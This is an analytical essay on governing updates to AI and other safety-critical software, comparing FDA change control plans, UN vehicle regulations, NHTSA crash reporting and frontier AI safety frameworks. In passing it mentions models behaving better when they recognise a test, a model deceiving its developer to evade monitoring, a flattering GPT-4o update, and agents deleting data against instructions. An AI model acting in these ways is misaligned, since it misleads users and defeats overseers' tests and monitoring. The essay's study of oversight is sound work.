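Change control plans are still uncommon. Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one, as reported in Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Much of that period came before the final guidance, and the researchers could not say what else was discouraging manufacturers. Interest is growing outside the United States, and an international forum of device regulators has issued guidance on such plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

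IMVARIA, for example, recently updated its Fibresolve software under an authorised plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that resembles many other diseases. The first version used only the scan, while the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study partly from IMVARIA, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required evidence that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse at detecting the disease or at ruling it out.

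Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, a net gain of three detected cases among the 83 patients who had the disease. Allowing for chance, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1. The update passed because even a 1.2-point loss was well within the limit, but the study did not show that the new version was better.

Ten points is a generous allowance for software that detects only 41% of cases. If a company also keeps choosing versions by their results on the same patients, the software may end up working better for them than for other patients. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

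### Learning systems in the EU and in vehicles

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act similarly exempts changes to high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale, provided that the provider had determined the changes by the time of the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The article does not apply to general-purpose models as such.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. A provider might commit to monthly retraining with a minimum sensitivity of 90%, or write only "periodic retraining", which would permit almost anything. For many high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it could approve its own vague plan.

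González and colleagues found that neither the American nor the European rules define what counts as worse performance. They want manufacturers to define it before approval, including what to do with a version that is better for some patients and worse for others. Once a manufacturer has paid for the retraining, it has an incentive to choose a definition that lets it release the new version.

Vehicle regulators take a stricter position. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN document on AI in vehicles, regulated safety systems do not learn in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which must go through validation, verification and assessment again before the manufacturer sends it to cars as a controlled update under UN R156. Manufacturers can still collect data from the road, but cars benefit from it only when they receive the new version.

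Preventing cars from learning individually keeps each car's software identical to a version that someone has tested. If every car learned from its own driver, two cars with the same software identification number (RXSWIN) could brake differently, and neither might match the version in the test report. The authority examines the manufacturer's update procedures in advance, but it does not approve particular future changes in advance.

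### An example plan for a monthly update

No authority approves change control plans for frontier models, but it is possible to draft one. Suppose a company fine-tunes its general-purpose assistant each month to make its answers more accurate and better written. An outside evaluator has assessed the current version, and a regulator is willing to approve a plan for the next six updates.

**Planned changes.** The company may fine-tune the weights on up to 100 million tokens of new examples that its staff have reviewed. It must use the same training method and reward signals as before. The plan does not cover new tools, changes to the system prompt or filters, or new groups of users, such as children.

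**Tests.** Before each release, the company runs four tests of 10,000 prompts each on the complete service and compares the results with those of the assessed version:

- The dose test measures how often the assistant answers questions about drug doses correctly.
- The misuse test measures how often it answers dangerous requests.
- The over-refusal test measures how often it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.
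- The flattery test measures how often it agrees with a user who is wrong.

**Release and stop rule.** The new version goes to 1% of users for two days, then 10% for five days, then everyone. The company restores the previous version if the new version's users report at least 20% more bad answers than an equally large group still using the previous version, or if reviewers link the update to a case of serious harm. After two failed updates in a row, the company suspends the plan until the regulator has reviewed it.

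**Impact assessment.** Training on well-liked answers could make the assistant flatter users more, and training it to be more helpful could weaken its refusals. The company identifies the test that covers each risk and considers the combined effect of all six updates.

The first three months might look like this, with all scores as percentages:

| Test | Assessed version | Limit | March | April | May |
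|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose (correct) | 90.0 | At least 88.0 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Misuse (answered) | 1.0 | At most 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Over-refusal (refused) | 4.0 | At most 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Flattery (wrongly agreed) | 8.0 | At most 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 10.8 |

The company releases the March and April versions but not the May one. Flattery rose by only about a point each month, so the May version would have passed if the company had compared it only with April's and allowed a two-point rise. A stricter plan would have stopped the April version too. The April flattery score, measured on 10,000 prompts, has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the true figure could be above 10%. The Fibresolve plan accounted for this kind of uncertainty.

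The company might respond to the failure in May by training several slightly different versions and releasing whichever passes. If a harmful version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of five such versions passes is 41%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts each month and require the company to report all of them.

### What the plan would catch and miss

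The tests would catch a gradual rise in flattery, a loss of medical knowledge, or refusals that had become too weak or too strict, provided the prompts resembled what users ask. The narrow list of permitted changes would give some protection against harms that nobody has thought to measure. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal, so it would have fallen outside this plan whatever its test results.

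The staged release would detect common problems. If the service handles 10 million conversations a day, the first stage covers about 200,000 of them. If users normally report one conversation in 200, the company would expect 1,000 reports, and an extra 200 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But a harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would occur only about twice at this stage, and the users might not report it.

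The plan would also miss harms that develop slowly, such as users becoming too dependent on the assistant over several months. The tests might not cover a language in which refusals had weakened, and a model that could recognise a test might behave better during it. Faults like those in Anthropic's serving software in 2025 could begin between updates and affect the old and new versions equally, so comparing the two groups would not reveal them.

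### Whether anyone can set limits on future changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether the developer of a general-purpose model could plan for certain kinds and amounts of change. One way would be to calculate an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour. They knew of no technique that could do this and doubted that one would appear soon. In deep learning, the method behind today's large models, developers generally have no guarantee that they can predict the effect of new data, or of most methods for editing a model's knowledge or making it forget something.

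A change control plan can restrict the retraining procedure and the test results even when the effect of the training is unpredictable. The maker of the intensive care alarm, for example, does not have to know what retraining will do to its model. It promises to measure certain results afterwards and to withhold the new version if they fall outside the limits.

That reply is more convincing for the alarm than for the assistant. False alarms and missed emergencies cover most of what can go wrong with the alarm's model, so limits on those two measures come close to limiting its behaviour. Four tests cover very little of what people do with a general-purpose assistant, and Pacchiardi and colleagues' doubt still applies to everything the tests leave out.

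Experience with earlier updates would help, but slowly. After 24 monthly updates without a serious problem, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as about 12% per update, at the 95% confidence level. A first plan should therefore be narrow and short, and the regulator could allow larger changes as the record grows. The first plan could reasonably cover fine-tuning with a familiar method. A new generation of the model, with new abilities, would still need a full assessment.

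### Products built on another company's model

A change control plan is harder to follow when another company controls the model. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August, and it had drawn more than 500 comments when RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published its article *GenAI*. One problem the FDA raises is that a device may change because the developer of the underlying model has updated that model. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering responses that range from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change. Change control plans are one option for changes that the manufacturer can anticipate.

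The manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) says the FDA wants suggestions for how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. The FDA also proposes voluntary "master files", in which model developers would give information directly to the agency. With the developer's permission, manufacturers could refer to a file in their own applications.

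Such a file could include a plan like the one for the monthly update. Device makers would then know which parts of the model might change and how far its score on each test might move. They would still need to set their own limits, because a two-point fall in accuracy on drug doses might be acceptable in a general assistant but not in software that recommends doses to nurses.

### Models that keep learning

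The monthly plan requires a separate version to test. With continual learning, a model would keep updating its own weights from what it encountered in use, so there might be no separate version to assess. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could do this by December 2025. Some products had moved in that direction. The coding company Cursor was updating one of its models several times a day, and several labs offered memory features that carry information about a user from one session to the next.

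Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, argues that continual learning would weaken rules that treat a model as a finished product. An audit before release might find that a model cannot help much with biological weapons, but a copy in a university laboratory could gradually learn enough to help. The computing power used in the original training would also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. If each user's copy learned separately, there could be at least as many models as users.

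It would also be harder to decide who is responsible. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally makes it discriminate again. The agent causes the change but is the least able to detect or prevent it. Rules that focus on the developer's conduct would not solve this if the important changes happened after release.

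The vehicle approach would forbid learning in use and require a new version for each change. The FDA is more flexible and will consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, but it suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for those updates. For a single model that all users share, a plan could create a distinct update to test by having the company save a copy of the model every day. If a copy failed the tests, the company would return to the last one that passed.

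Separate copies would be much harder to test. Running the four tests on a million users' copies would take 40 billion prompts. The company could instead test a random 1,000 copies with 40 million prompts, but if they all passed, it could be 95% confident only that no more than 3,000 of the million were faulty. If one user had deliberately trained away the safeguards, the sample would have a one in 1,000 chance of including that copy. Closer monitoring of individual copies might find it, but Wilf-Townsend warns that this could raise serious privacy concerns.

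Regulators could instead restrict what a model can learn, although Wilf-Townsend leaves open whether developers will be able to permit some changes and block others. A ban on changing a model's weights while it is in use would be simpler, but it would not cover memory features. An assistant that remembers a user's false beliefs about a medicine could start giving that user worse advice without any change to its weights.

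## Auditing the company's update process

Examining changes one at a time works only if the authority can keep up. RDW spent more than 18 months assessing Tesla's FSD Supervised, and a manufacturer that updated its cars every month would have released 18 more versions in that time. Vehicle regulators therefore also certify a manufacturer's procedures for making updates. If the procedures are sound, the authority can leave most releases to the company and look closely at a few.

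VCA describes auditing a manufacturer's update process as very different from conventional vehicle regulation, where engineers usually measure a car against a limit, such as a stopping distance. For software updates, auditors read the manufacturer's documents and interview the people involved.

### The SUMS certificate

A manufacturer needs a certificate of compliance for its software update management system (SUMS) before it can get a vehicle type approved under UN R156. To get the certificate, it submits documents describing the system and a signed declaration, and must show the authority that its procedures meet the regulation. In the Netherlands, RDW or a technical service it has designated does the audit, according to RDW's *Software updates*. For the vehicle type approval, the authority or technical service also tests a sample vehicle to check that the manufacturer has done what its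 documents describe.

UN R156 lists twelve procedures that the audit must cover, including the impact test, the handling of the RXSWIN register and the notices to users. The manufacturer must also be able to identify every version of the relevant software and hardware, work out which cars an update is for, and produce its records when an authority asks.

UN R156 also requires the manufacturer to protect updates, and the system that delivers them, from tampering. If an update needs skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, it may be installed only when a qualified person is present or in control of the process. The manufacturer must also show that its methods for testing software are "appropriate". The regulation doesn't specify how many tests to run or what the pass marks should be, so much depends on the auditor's judgement.

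For each update, the manufacturer must record the purpose, the test confirmation, the list of vehicles, and the hardware and software of each relevant approved system before and after the update. It must also record the conditions for installing the update and whether the update affects any legal requirement for those systems. The manufacturer must keep any material it made available to inspectors at the time of approval for at least ten years after production ends.

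Such records let an auditor check a sample of updates, which is a good way to find frequent lapses but often misses rare ones. Suppose a company releases 300 updates in a year and an auditor picks 30 at random. If the company skipped a required test on 30 of the 300, the auditor has about a 4% chance of missing every case. If it skipped the test on six, the chance of missing them all is 53%.

The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority that issued it can check at any time whether the manufacturer still complies, and can withdraw the certificate if it doesn't. The manufacturer must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance, and the authority then decides whether new checks are necessary. When the regulation changes, the manufacturer may have to change its procedures too. Certificates under the revised regulation therefore state which version they cover, as GlobalAutoRegs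 notes.

Existing vehicle approvals remain valid when a SUMS certificate expires. This protects people who bought an approved car and had no control over the manufacturer's certification. The rule mentions only expiry, not withdrawal by an authority.

A similar rule would suit hosted AI models. If a developer's certificate expired, its customers could keep using the current version, but the developer could release only urgent fixes until it passed another audit. A hospital using the model wouldn't suddenly lose it, and the developer would have a strong reason to renew on time. A three-year certificate would be too long for AI developers, though. OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, o1, appeared in September 2024, and most of its competitors soon adopted similar training methods. An audit of one of these developers a year earlier would have covered a process that had since changed.

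### Safety management for automated driving

UN R185 applies the same idea to more of the manufacturer's work by requiring makers of automated driving systems to have an audited safety management system, according to UN News. A SUMS covers how a company prepares and delivers updates, whereas a safety management system covers how it finds and controls hazards in general, including those an update might introduce.

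Under the draft sent for adoption, the approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case, and regulators check whether its driving scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Similar requirements appear in a parallel set of rules for countries that do not use UN type approval, such as the United States. The draft rules required the safety management system to cover development, production, deployment and the period afterwards, with regular independent internal and external audits, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

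Auditors may find the new regulation, UN R185, awkward to apply. In October 2026 the UK identified some requirements that had no assessment instructions and some instructions that matched no requirement. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a British paper on approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. The software supplier could then have its own audit, which would not need repeating for every car that used the system. But the paper warned that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A company that builds a medical product on another company's AI model faces much the same problems.

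In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested going further for AI in vehicles, with an "AI management system" that would cover a manufacturer's training data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve model updates. This is only a proposal, and it conflicts with the stricter view that each retrained version needs a fresh assessment before it is sent to cars.

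### When two authorities share the work

In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which one authority had issued a management system certificate and another had approved the vehicle. This split caused problems with assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026). UN R155, the companion regulation on cyber security, requires a similar certificate.

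Such problems may arise because UN R156 gives the power to recheck a certificate to the authority that issued it. Suppose authority A certifies a manufacturer's procedures, and the manufacturer then asks authority B to approve one of its cars. B discovers that the car accepts an update intended for a different model. B can refuse the approval, but the fault probably lies in the procedure for matching updates to cars. A is responsible for the certificate covering that procedure and may not know about B's test.

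Germany proposed that the same authority issue both documents. By May, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK had joined the proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In 2022, France had instead proposed guidance clarifying that authorities could recognise each other's cyber security certificates (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2022).

Critics of the German proposal objected that a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, while large manufacturers use several approval authorities. Under the proposal, a manufacturer that used three authorities would need three certificates for the same procedures. If one authority then withdrew its certificate, it would be unclear what should happen to the other two. Comments summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *CSMS and SUMS* added that ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the common standards for quality and environmental management, have no such rule.

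Industry groups suggested letting one authority accept another's certificate if both agreed and recorded the agreement in the approval documents (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30*, 2026). In June they had also proposed letting the authority approving the vehicle demand more information about the management system and refuse approval if it didn't get enough. The UN working party adopted an amended version of the same-authority proposal in September. The final vote is due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026).

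The industry's alternative looks more practical for AI, because no single authority approves frontier models and the people who examine a developer's procedures will often not be those who test a particular version. An evaluator who finds a fault in an update should at least be able to see the relevant part of the process audit, and the process auditor should be told about the fault.

### What AI developers' safety frameworks cover

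An AI company's closest equivalent to a SUMS is its safety framework, a published policy on how it will test models for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twenty companies had agreed to write one by December 2025 and twelve had published theirs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, so it is not a neutral judge of their value.

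All twelve frameworks described some form of accountability and explained how the company would revise the policy. Nine set out when or how often the company would evaluate its models, typically during training and before and after release. Nine defined capability levels that would require stronger safeguards. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

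Some frameworks dealt with updates directly. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covered incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covered significant deployment changes, such as new features, if the existing safety reports no longer reasonably applied. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2025, called for a full assessment if a model had become notably more capable in risky areas or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

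Anthropic's six-month rule would catch small updates that add up, but both policies focused mainly on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered either, since it made the model more agreeable but not much more capable.

The companies did most of the checking themselves. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed evidence and advised the company's leadership. Anthropic planned to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it had followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

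A developer can also rewrite its framework. In December 2025 METR counted Anthropic among eight companies that said they would halt development if a dangerous capability emerged before suitable safeguards were ready. Two months later Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. In November 2026 critics cited the decision in a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

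Anthropic's argument may be right, and a company should be able to correct a bad policy. But for an auditor, the change means that a company can fail a standard one month and meet it the next without doing anything differently. A vehicle manufacturer can redesign its own procedures but cannot change the requirements in UN R156.

### Legal duties to follow a framework

California's SB 53 makes part of this binding. The law, as METR quotes it, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer still writes much of its own standard, but the law requires it to follow that standard while it is in force.

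The EU's code of practice is more specific about what a company's framework must contain. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so the company can check whether an update has moved the model into that tier. At least once a year, a signatory reviews its framework and whether it has followed it. It gives the EU's AI Office the full text, but the public may see only a summary.

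| | Vehicle maker's SUMS | AI developer's safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | UN R156 | Mostly the developer, within limits set by SB 53 or the EU code |
| Who checks it | An approval authority or technical service | The developer and any outside reviewers it invites, with oversight by the AI Office and California |
| How long it lasts | Three years at most, then a new assessment | Until the developer changes it, with yearly reviews |
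| What happens when the company changes it | The authority decides whether to make new checks | The developer publishes the change or notifies the AI Office |
| Approval needed before release | Yes, for a new vehicle type | No |

Both AI regimes give regulators a document to compare with the company's conduct, but neither requires the company to pass an audit before it can release updates. A framework is also difficult to enforce without records of each update, like those UN R156 requires, because regulators need them to check whether the company followed its framework on a given date.

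### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two companies gave outside evaluators much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, announced that six METR employees had received access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

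OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations that study how AI models behave or work internally: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator with this kind of access could learn things that no test of a finished model would reveal. It might find that staff had raised concerns about an update, as OpenAI's expert testers did in April 2025, and see how managers responded. It could also compare the tests the company promised in its framework with the tests its engineers ran.

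Because models change so often, a report published two months late may describe a version the company has already replaced, so customers would learn about the risk after they had already taken it. One solution would be to let the company delay technical details but not a brief public notice that the evaluator has found a serious problem.

The comparison with bank examiners also has limits. Examiners work for a government agency, and a bank cannot make them leave. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have access because the companies agreed to it. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access has a reason to avoid a serious conflict with the company, though this doesn't make its findings wrong.

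### Regulating the company instead of each model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a broader proposal, also modeled partly on bank supervision, that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. The law might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research passed a certain amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems at the time.

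Much of their argument is about the weaknesses of rules based on training compute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

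Training compute is also hard to count. Developers may use one model to generate training data for another, and it is unclear whether the compute used for that data should count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so they repeat some of the work. If a model kept learning in use, all the compute used to run it might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but expect states to answer them differently and companies to design models that stay just below the threshold.

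A company is a more stable thing to regulate than a model that changes every week. The law would still apply whether the company changed the weights, the system prompt or the router, and nobody would have to decide whether the result was legally a new model. Regulators could also examine activities that are not specific to one model, such as how the company guards its research secrets or watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems.

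But the law must also say what the companies it covers have to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave those duties open and accept that some requirements might still concern a model's properties. A regulator would therefore still need rules on which updates require a new assessment. A spending threshold could also miss a small company that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, since this takes little money. Vehicle regulators don't have to choose between regulating the company and regulating the product, because UN R156 requires both a certificate for the company's procedures and an approval for the vehicle type.

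### Harmful updates from sound procedures

A company can follow good procedures and still release a bad update. OpenAI put its April 2025 update to GPT-4o through its usual checks, and an auditor who only confirmed that those checks were done would have found little wrong.

A better audit might have found the weakness. An auditor could have gone through OpenAI's Model Spec, asked which test covered each behaviour it discouraged, and found that no test covered flattery. The auditor could also have asked what happened when expert testers disagreed with the test results.

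The bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning in March 2026 would have been harder to prevent by auditing the update process, because it got past a thorough set of reviews and tests. An auditor might reasonably have approved that process beforehand.

Procedural audits can also encourage companies to produce paperwork just for the auditor. A developer may add a form confirming that someone has considered every risk, but staff can fill it in without thinking about the risks. To find out whether they did, the auditor has to examine the updates themselves.

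AI developers could make this audit easier than carmakers can. If a developer keeps the weights, prompts, filters and serving software of each build, an auditor can choose ten past updates at random, run them again and compare the results with the developer's records. The auditor can also add tests the developer didn't think of. If several of the ten updates had made the model noticeably worse in ways the developer had missed, the auditor would have good reason to refuse the certificate, even if the paperwork was complete.

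## Monitoring and reporting during use

Some faults appear only after release, even with thorough testing of updates and close audits of a company's procedures. Vehicle regulators therefore also require manufacturers to report certain events on the road. AI developers now have reporting duties too, but these mainly cover deaths, serious injuries and catastrophes.

### Reporting under UN R185

UN R185 and a parallel set of global rules both require manufacturers of automated driving systems to monitor vehicles in use. According to comments by Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the draft global rules set out three kinds of report: timely notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant events, and periodic reports on broader trends.

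One of the reportable occurrences in Annex 3 of UN R185 is a failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition" when necessary, for example when a car that can no longer drive itself safely fails to pull over and stop. This item concerns what the system did, so an authority could learn of a fault before it injures anyone.

Such lists are hard to write. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, the text does not require a report if the car does reach this condition but stops in an unsafe place, which the regulation does not define. A car that stopped just past a blind bend could therefore go unreported unless something else triggered a report.

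GlobalAutoRegs notes that the UN's experts have drafted guidance with report templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. The vehicle forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The regulation could therefore take effect about two months before its guidance. The experts have also listed in-service reporting among the provisions to amend or improve.

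Vehicles must also carry a system that records safety-relevant data about the automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Investigators need such records to establish what Consumer Reports wants every American crash report to cover, including whether the driving system was outside its operational design domain, whether it had failed, and whether it had asked a human to take over.

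Manufacturers should also revise the safety case based on what they learn this way. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed revision of the explanatory text, links the monitoring of occurrences to analysis, system updates and continuous improvement. Suppose a manufacturer argues in its safety case that a car can always pull over in snow because heaters keep its cameras clear, and 12 cars then fail to pull over in one storm. The manufacturer can't rely on that argument again until it has fixed the heaters or excluded heavy snow from the operational design domain. If the fix is a software update, it also has to go through the impact test in UN R156.

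### American crash reports

The United States collects crash reports on a large scale. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies named in its order to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver must stay attentive. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

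A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needs towing. The company must report less serious crashes involving these systems by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle or object.

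The order covers any crash in which the system was on at some point in the previous 30 seconds. Without this window, a crash would not be covered if the system handed control to the driver a moment before impact. The order can also cover crashes in which the vehicle touched nothing. If the vehicle brakes suddenly and another car swerves into a wall, the company may have to report the crash.

The five-day reporting period starts when the company hears of an alleged crash from any source, including the news, even if it has not checked the facts. NHTSA refused requests to add independent verification because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. It expects 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking about two hours to prepare, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

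Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million. It also reviewed its earlier reports and amended four of them to explain what the automated system had done.

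### Which software was driving

The reports are less useful for judging updates because they may not show which software the car was running. From May 2023, the form had separate fields for the versions of the whole system, its hardware and its software, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025). But companies could claim that any of the three was confidential.

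The 2025 order refers instead to an "automation feature version", which it describes as a trade name or other designator. A trade name can stay the same through dozens of updates. The order also lists every field that companies may claim as confidential, and the list has no separate field for software version. Either companies now have to disclose it or, more probably, NHTSA removed the field when it shortened the form.

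NHTSA can still work out the version, because it receives the vehicle's identification number and can ask the manufacturer what was installed that day. Outside researchers cannot, because the public data omit the last six characters of that number and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the feature version. Companies can also ask it to withhold whether the car was within its operational design domain and parts of the written description. Consumer Reports (2026) objected in May that these details may be critical.

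European authorities can connect a car to its software more directly, using the RXSWIN and the manufacturer's update records. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, has chapters on monitoring and software identification.

### Crash counts without mileage

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Without those figures, crash counts can't show whether a company with 50 crashes is more or less safe than one with 10. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* adds that a manufacturer whose cars send it detailed data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

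The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, ran into these problems when it compared highly automated vehicles with human drivers. It excluded 25% of the unique records because the incident wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then judged 78% of the remaining crashes less severe than the crashes people typically report to the police. That left about 165 of every 1,000 records for the comparison. IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage for each fleet, by location.

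NHTSA declined to require mileage data, describing the order as an early-warning system for finding defects, not a way to rank companies. It says it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This is a fair defence for crashes with an obvious cause, but an update that makes a common type of crash slightly more frequent may never produce a crash that looks unusual, and only a rate per mile would reveal it. NHTSA also rejected reports of near misses because of the extra work. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could reconsider then.

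### What AI developers must report

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable GPAI models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one in which AI directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
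- serious harm to property or the environment.

The code of practice adds reporting deadlines and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. After its first report, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

California's SB 53 covers fewer events. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury. So does harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The only other type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is injured, but it must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show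 a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | Death, hospital treatment or other serious crash | 5 days |
| NHTSA's order | Less serious crash of an automated driving system | 15th of the next month |
| EU code | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
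| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours once it takes effect.

The European deadlines apply only once the developer knows that its model was involved and at least suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model led to the harm. A carmaker has to report even an alleged crash and can argue about the cause later. This difference is partly justified, because a crash is easier to recognise than a conversation's effect on someone's health. But it also allows a developer that investigates slowly to report late.

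Neither regime would have called for a report on the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, even across millions of answers, if it caused no identifiable serious harm. If a user had stopped taking medication with ChatGPT's encouragement and become seriously ill, the EU code would have called for a report within 15 days, had it been in force. SB 53 would not have, because the illness fits none of its categories.

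The public also has no official count of incidents. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, to publish anonymised summaries every year, but only from January 2027. The EU code does not commit the AI Office to publishing figures. NHTSA, by contrast, releases data on individual crashes every month.

### A reportable event, its version and its rate

Most of the AI triggers describe harm that has already happened. A list of reportable behaviours, such as the failure to pull over in UN R185, would give regulators earlier warning. Each behaviour would need an exposure figure, a count of the times it could have occurred. The table gives a few examples.

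| Behaviour | Exposure figure |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes or sends something after the user told it not to | Tasks in which the agent could delete or send things |
| The model recommends a dangerous drug dose | Conversations about doses |
| The model encourages a user to stop medical treatment | Conversations in which a user considers stopping |
| The model answers a request that its filter should have blocked | Requests of that kind |

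Monthly totals could be enough for these, with individual reports only for serious cases. The list would have to change as people found new uses for the models, and it would miss faults that nobody had thought of. An open category for unexpected behaviour would help capture those, though companies would interpret it in different ways.

Each report should also include the build identifier. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require a version. Reports under the EU code identify the model involved, but a name such as GPT-4o can cover many builds.

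Suppose a service has 40 reportable events in March, in 200 million conversations, and 60 in April, in 400 million. The number of events has gone up, but the rate has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15 per million. Now suppose the company introduced a new build during April:

| Build in April | Conversations | Events | Events per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 300 million | 30 | 0.10 |
| New | 100 million | 30 | 0.30 |

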